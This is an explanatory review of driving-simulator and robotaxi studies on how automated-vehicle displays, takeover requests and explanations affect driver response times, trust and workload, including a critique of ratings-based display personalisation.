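Results also vary across the 25 simulator studies in a review from Delft University of Technology. The review was first published in 2021 and is a chapter of Kim's (2024) thesis, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*. Drivers responded significantly faster with the more advanced interface in 17 of 27 comparisons and significantly more slowly in three. The review covers simple sounds and vibrations as well as explanations, so the 17 faster results can't all be counted as evidence for giving reasons.

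The two experiments that added an explanation to a sound had opposite results. In one, drivers who heard a spoken reason after the beep put their hands on the wheel sooner, though they looked up no sooner. In the other, adding a symbol for holding the steering wheel increased takeover time from 4.3 to 4.9 seconds. This fits the idea that drivers can listen while they look for the hazard but have to look away from the road to read. However, the symbol showed drivers what to do rather than why, so the two explanations differed in content as well as in whether drivers heard or saw them.

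Augmented reality did not significantly change when drivers first intervened in any of the four experiments that tested it, but it did affect how they drove afterwards. Kim describes a 2014 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one group saw the dangerous area marked in red and another saw a safe path marked in green. Drivers shown the green path all steered around the obstacle on a similar line. A quarter of those shown the red area braked to a stop without changing lanes, and nobody in that group checked the adjacent lane while changing lanes.

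The green path corresponds to "how" and the red area to "why". On this evidence, drivers follow a recommended manoeuvre quite closely, which helps if the path is clear. But a car often hands over control because it can't interpret the road ahead, and any path it recommends then may be unreliable. Showing the reason for the request could be safer, provided the car has identified the problem correctly. In one of the voice-agent experiments, drivers took almost a second longer to take over when the robot's statements were unreliable.

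### Reasons that arrive before the request

A car can avoid much of the trade-off by explaining a problem before it needs the driver to take over. *Designing transparency for automated driving*, a 2025 study by Huang, Wu and Zhang, is a good example. As the simulated car became less certain, its ambient lighting changed from green to yellow to red. The light stayed constant, blinked, or "breathed" by slowly brightening and dimming.

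Three of the six groups also saw a written reason when the light turned red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". The takeover alert came later, when the car detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead. Drivers then had 3 seconds to respond, half the shorter time budget in the truck experiment. In the dense fog, they could therefore read about the visibility before those 3 seconds began, but not about the stopped vehicle.

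Drivers who saw the reasons responded significantly faster and kept a longer minimum time to collision, which is the time before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Some took over before the alert. These early takeovers were a sensible response to a real hazard, whereas in the truck experiment unprompted takeovers counted against a display. They may also explain part of the faster average response.

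However, drivers found the car less useful and less acceptable when it gave reasons, and their lane position varied more. The researchers interpret the variation as less stable driving, but it could also come from the manoeuvre itself. Drivers had to steer around the stopped vehicle, and someone who starts early may move across further or for longer.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The takeover tests used about 84 events from at most 54 people, and apparently treated each event as if it came from a different person. The result for lane position (p = 0.047) may well not remain significant in a test that accounts for this. The results for response time and time to collision (both p = 0.007) are more likely to remain significant.

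Whether the light was constant, blinking or breathing had no significant effect on any takeover measure, but blinking and breathing both increased workload compared with constant light. Huang, Wu and Zhang nonetheless recommend breathing light when safety is the priority, largely because it raised drivers' physiological arousal. Judging by their takeover results, constant light with a written reason seems a better choice. Every group had coloured light, so the results don't show whether the light itself helped.

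### When drivers wait for the alarm

Information before a request may also be needed to counter an effect of the request itself. In a University of Toronto experiment, He, Kanaan and Donmez, in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, had 48 people supervise level 2 automation while a word-matching task was available on a separate screen. Each of three groups had a different display:

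- **Basic:** whether the automation was on.
- **Requests and capability:** the same, plus takeover requests and bars on the road that showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the car would be unable to stop in time.
- **Added traffic:** all of this, plus a small, continuously updated map of nearby vehicles, their possible paths and potential conflicts.

Each driver faced eight developing conflicts, such as a line of vehicles slowing behind a tractor. The researchers looked for signs that drivers anticipated the conflict, such as slowing down or moving a foot towards the brake, before the vehicle ahead braked or another vehicle signalled that it would cut in.

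Drivers with requests and capability bars were less likely to anticipate a conflict than drivers with the basic display. None of them intervened before the conflict became unmistakable, although a few got ready to. They also looked at the warning signs later and spent more time on the word task. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as reliance on the request. When the traffic map was added, the odds of anticipating a conflict were about 2.6 times as high as with the basic display.

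Requests can make drivers less likely to prevent an emergency, but they still helped when drivers had to act to avoid a collision. In those cases, the smallest gap to the other vehicle, in seconds, was longest with the traffic map, shorter with requests and capability bars alone, and shortest with the basic display. When the car could handle the conflict itself, drivers with only the requests and bars had smaller gaps than the other two groups.

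Choosing a display by drivers' trust would have led to the wrong choice. On a seven-point scale, drivers who saw requests and capability bars rated their trust 1.6 points higher than the basic group did, but those who also saw the traffic map rated it only 0.9 points higher. Drivers were also more satisfied without the map. Workload did not differ significantly between the three displays, averaging 34.5 out of 100 with the map and 31.2 without it.

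The requests never failed in this experiment, so relying on them was less risky than it would be on a road. The map was also unrealistically good, because the simulator supplied the position and speed of every vehicle. A real car would need to receive much of that information from other vehicles and roadside equipment. No group had the map alone, so it is unclear whether it would work without the capability bars.

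A standby driver at automation level 3 is harder to inform, because someone reading a book won't see a map on the windshield. In one experiment described in the Delft review, interrupting a film every 30 seconds to show the road ahead shortened takeover times and improved situation awareness. In another experiment, short messages appeared on the device the driver was playing a game on. Drivers looked at the road after about eight in ten messages about surrounding vehicles but only about two in ten messages about the car's own actions, and neither kind significantly changed takeover time. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) explores touch as another way to tell busy drivers about road conditions.

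Frequent interruptions defeat much of the purpose of level 3 automation, so the car should save them for problems it can foresee. It can warn of fog or mapped roadworks a minute ahead, when the driver can easily spare the time to read a sentence. It can't give that much warning of a ladder that has just fallen off a truck, so that request has to be short enough to leave the driver time to steer.

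## Repeated exposure: a three-day study and robotaxi rides

Most people in these experiments used an unfamiliar display, usually for less than an hour. Someone who rides in the same car every day may learn to read its display at a glance, or may stop looking at it. A few recent studies have followed people past their first session. In all of them, people were passengers at automation level 4, so the studies can't show how familiarity affects takeovers.

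### Letting ratings choose the design

In July 2026, Colley and colleagues published a study that followed 74 people online for three days. The windshield graphics resembled those in their 2022 study, but software adjusted them for each person based on that person's ratings. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had developed this method in *OptiCarVis* (2025) and tested it on 117 people in a single session.

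The software controls 16 settings. Seven of them switch an element on or off:

- colours on detected road users and signs
- symbols showing whether pedestrians are likely to cross
- the predicted paths of other vehicles
- the car's own planned path
- outlines of vehicles hidden behind buildings
- spheres over stretches of road where outside sensors send the car data
- a panel with the speed, time and destination

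The other nine settings change the size or transparency of these elements. Even with only five steps for each of those nine, there would be about 250 million combinations. Nobody can rate that many, so the software searches them with a technique called Bayesian optimisation:

1. The software shows the passenger a design on a 33-second simulated ride.
2. The passenger rates workload, trust, perceived safety and how predictable the car was, and says how useful, satisfying and attractive the graphics were.
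3. A statistical model uses the ratings so far to estimate how this person would rate designs they haven't seen, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The software picks the next design. It may choose one that the model expects to do well, or one so unlike the others that the model can't yet tell.

In the basic version, the first five designs are random and the model chooses up to ten more. The search ends early if the passenger gives perfect ratings on everything.

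A design can be better in one respect and worse in another, so the software drops a design only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose a passenger rates design A at 4 for trust and 5 for workload, where lower workload is better, B at 4.5 and 9, and C at 3.5 and 9. The software drops C because A is better on both measures. It keeps A and B because the choice between them depends on whether B's extra trust is worth its extra workload.

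### The designs people ended up with

In the single-session test, the software turned off many of the display elements, whereas people who designed their own display with checkboxes and sliders turned most of them on and made them fairly opaque. These people rated their perceived safety at −0.70 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.32 for people whose displays the software had tuned from a random start. People may ask for more graphics than they enjoy, as the 2022 study also suggested.

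However, a random design has about half of its elements switched off, so a sparse final display after 15 short rides may partly reflect where the search began. Some people started from their own design or from an average of designs by eight experts, and their final displays had more elements switched on. Starting from the experts' design shortened the search but didn't lead to better ratings.

The comparison of ratings also favours the software. For the tuned groups, *OptiCarVis* used the ratings of all the designs the software had kept for each person because they were rated well. People with a fixed design rated it once. If ratings vary a little from ride to ride, selecting the best of 15 will raise the average even when all the designs are equally good. Even with this advantage, designs tuned from a random start were significantly better than no graphics on only one measure, predictability.

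Participants' final designs differed a lot. Most left out the panel with the speed, but some kept it. One participant felt "more comfortable when I was not really seeing much" of the car's reasoning, while others were concerned when the spheres disappeared.

### Three days with and without updates

After the first day, Colley and colleagues randomly divided everyone who had seen graphics into two groups. One group kept the same design. For the other, the software proposed an updated design on each of the next two days, based on the previous day's ratings. Everyone rode the same three-minute simulated route once a day and rated the display afterwards.

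Ratings improved in the group with updates:

| Measure | Scale | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1–5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Workload | 1–20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety | −3 to 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Usefulness of the graphics | 1–7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Attractiveness of the graphics | 1–7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

In the group that kept the same design, perceived safety barely changed, and people rated the graphics less useful and less attractive as the days went on. The gap between the groups widened significantly for usefulness, attractiveness, workload and perceived safety.

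The evidence on trust is weaker. People with updates trusted the car significantly more on average over the three days, but that average includes the first day, before the groups were treated differently. The gap between the groups would have to grow to show that updates raised trust, and its growth was not significant (p is about 0.08, based on the published statistics). The group with updates also reported lower workload and slightly higher usefulness on the first day, so it may have been a little more favourable from the start.

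It is also unclear why the updates helped. The software may have found better designs, or people may have liked seeing something new on a route they had already ridden. Workload, perceived safety and usefulness improved mostly between the first and second days, which Colley and colleagues describe as a novelty-like pattern. A third group whose display changed at random would have helped separate the two explanations.

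### Trust can rise while the display stays the same

The earlier three-day study by Jansen and colleagues suggests that trust can grow without updates. Its 50 participants watched an eight-minute video of real traffic every morning and evening, always with the same coloured road users and pedestrian symbols. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on day one to 3.78 on day two and 3.92 on day three. This 0.49 gain was slightly larger than the 0.4 in the group with updates, although people who start lower have more room to rise.

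One possible reason is that each video in the earlier study was a new recording, which gave participants fresh evidence that the car could cope, whereas the 2026 study repeated one simulated route. But everyone in the earlier study saw the overlays, so trust might have risen just as much without them.

Practice did not make the overlays noticeably easier to use. Neither workload nor SART ratings of situation awareness changed significantly over the three days. One participant felt more familiar with the symbols by the second morning but still found them distracting. Others became wary again in the evening, when the software mistook lights for signs.

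Trust rose even though the software kept making such errors. Participants may have learned, correctly, that a flickering symbol didn't mean the car was about to crash. They may also have stopped taking the errors seriously, which would be overtrust. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Sixteen passengers in a driverless taxi

A car with an empty driver's seat might frighten people in a way that a video can't. In *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort* (2025), Xie, Wang and He tested a human–machine interface (HMI) in a commercial robotaxi in Guangzhou. Sixteen people who had never ridden in an automated vehicle each took two rides of about 30 minutes, at least three days apart. A screen on the headrest showed the car's planned path and the road users it had detected. For each person, a cover hid this information on one of the two rides.

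The display had no significant effect on trust or on how well people felt they could predict the car. It had little chance to make a difference, because the study also examined motion sickness and passengers had to watch a documentary throughout. Their pay depended partly on their answers to questions about the film, and an experimenter reminded them to watch if they looked away. The result therefore applies to a display at the edge of a busy passenger's view. A passenger looking out of the window might use it more.

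Xie and colleagues suggest that the display may have failed because it showed the car's action without the reason. That is possible, but the screen also showed detected pedestrians and vehicles, which often explain why a car is slowing down. The cover hid both these objects and the path, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What sixteen people can rule out

Each person rode both with and without the display, so a general tendency to trust technology cancels out. A rough estimate from the published figures is that the display raised or lowered the gain in trust during a ride by about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The true effect could be zero or nearly half a point. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 0.45 points.

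For comparison, the first ride raised trust by 0.55 points. The experiment makes it unlikely that the display changed trust by a full point for people like these, but the display's effect could still have been nearly as large as that of a first ride. The 32 rides came from only 16 people, who were 22.7 years old on average and prone to motion sickness. More rides with the same people would improve the estimate for this group but would not show how older passengers would react.

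The sample was large enough to detect the first ride's effect on trust, plausibly an increase of 0.23 to 0.88 points. Much of that gain lasted until the second ride, when trust was still 0.38 points above its original level. After the second ride it was 0.59 points above, so that ride added about 0.21 points, mostly by restoring what had faded since the first. The difference between the two gains was only just significant (p = 0.04), and we can't tell from two rides how trust would change over many more.

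Regular users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said they relaxed more gradually, as rides passed without problems, but some still avoided robotaxis in crowded places or bad weather. That caution seems reasonable, because fifteen kilometres without incident is very little evidence about a car that might fail once in many thousands of kilometres. A jump in trust after one smooth ride could therefore correct undertrust or create overtrust.

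### Should a familiar display show less?

None of these studies directly tested whether people want less information once they are used to the car. The 2026 study could have shown whether people's designs became sparser from day to day, but its records of the settings are incomplete. Usefulness dropped among people who kept the same design, which could mean that they wanted less information, that they were bored with the route, or that they wanted different information.

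The need for information may depend more on the traffic than on the number of rides. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 first-time passengers to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes. These passengers were free to look at the screen and had no film to watch. Trust fluctuated for 16 of them and rose fairly steadily for 11. Passengers mostly attributed the changes to how the car drove, such as how smoothly it braked or whether a lane change made sense.

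One passenger had stopped looking at the screen but started again when the traffic became complicated, and gained trust from seeing a motorcycle appear on it. However, more than half of the comments about the screen were negative, including complaints that it updated late and drew bicycles and tricycles identically. Together, the comments support a simple display that adds detail in difficult traffic, though remarks from a few passengers are weak evidence for a design rule.

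This suggests that a fixed display with all three transparency levels should keep the planned path available and explain the car's actions when they are puzzling. A passenger on a fiftieth ride probably doesn't need to be told why the car is waiting at a red light, but may still want to know why it has stopped in an empty street.

The case for adapting the display to each person is plausible but unproven. People's tuned designs varied widely, which could reflect real differences in taste or chance in a short search. A simple test would show people their own tuned design and a stranger's without saying which was which. If they rated both equally highly, a carmaker could give everyone the same sparse display and a menu for changing it.

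Adapting the display is riskier for someone who may have to drive. Colley and colleagues warn that changing a layout can cause problems once a driver is used to it. A driver with seven seconds to take over shouldn't have to search for a symbol that moved or vanished last week, so the car should at least keep takeover requests and safety warnings fixed.

The software also treats higher trust as better. In *OptiCarVis*, the graphics marked every relevant object correctly, but with a real car's imperfect sensors, the same software could learn that people are happier when the display hides errors. A supervisor at automation level 2 needs to see those errors, so the software should favour displays that lead to better decisions about when to leave the car in control, even if they lower trust.
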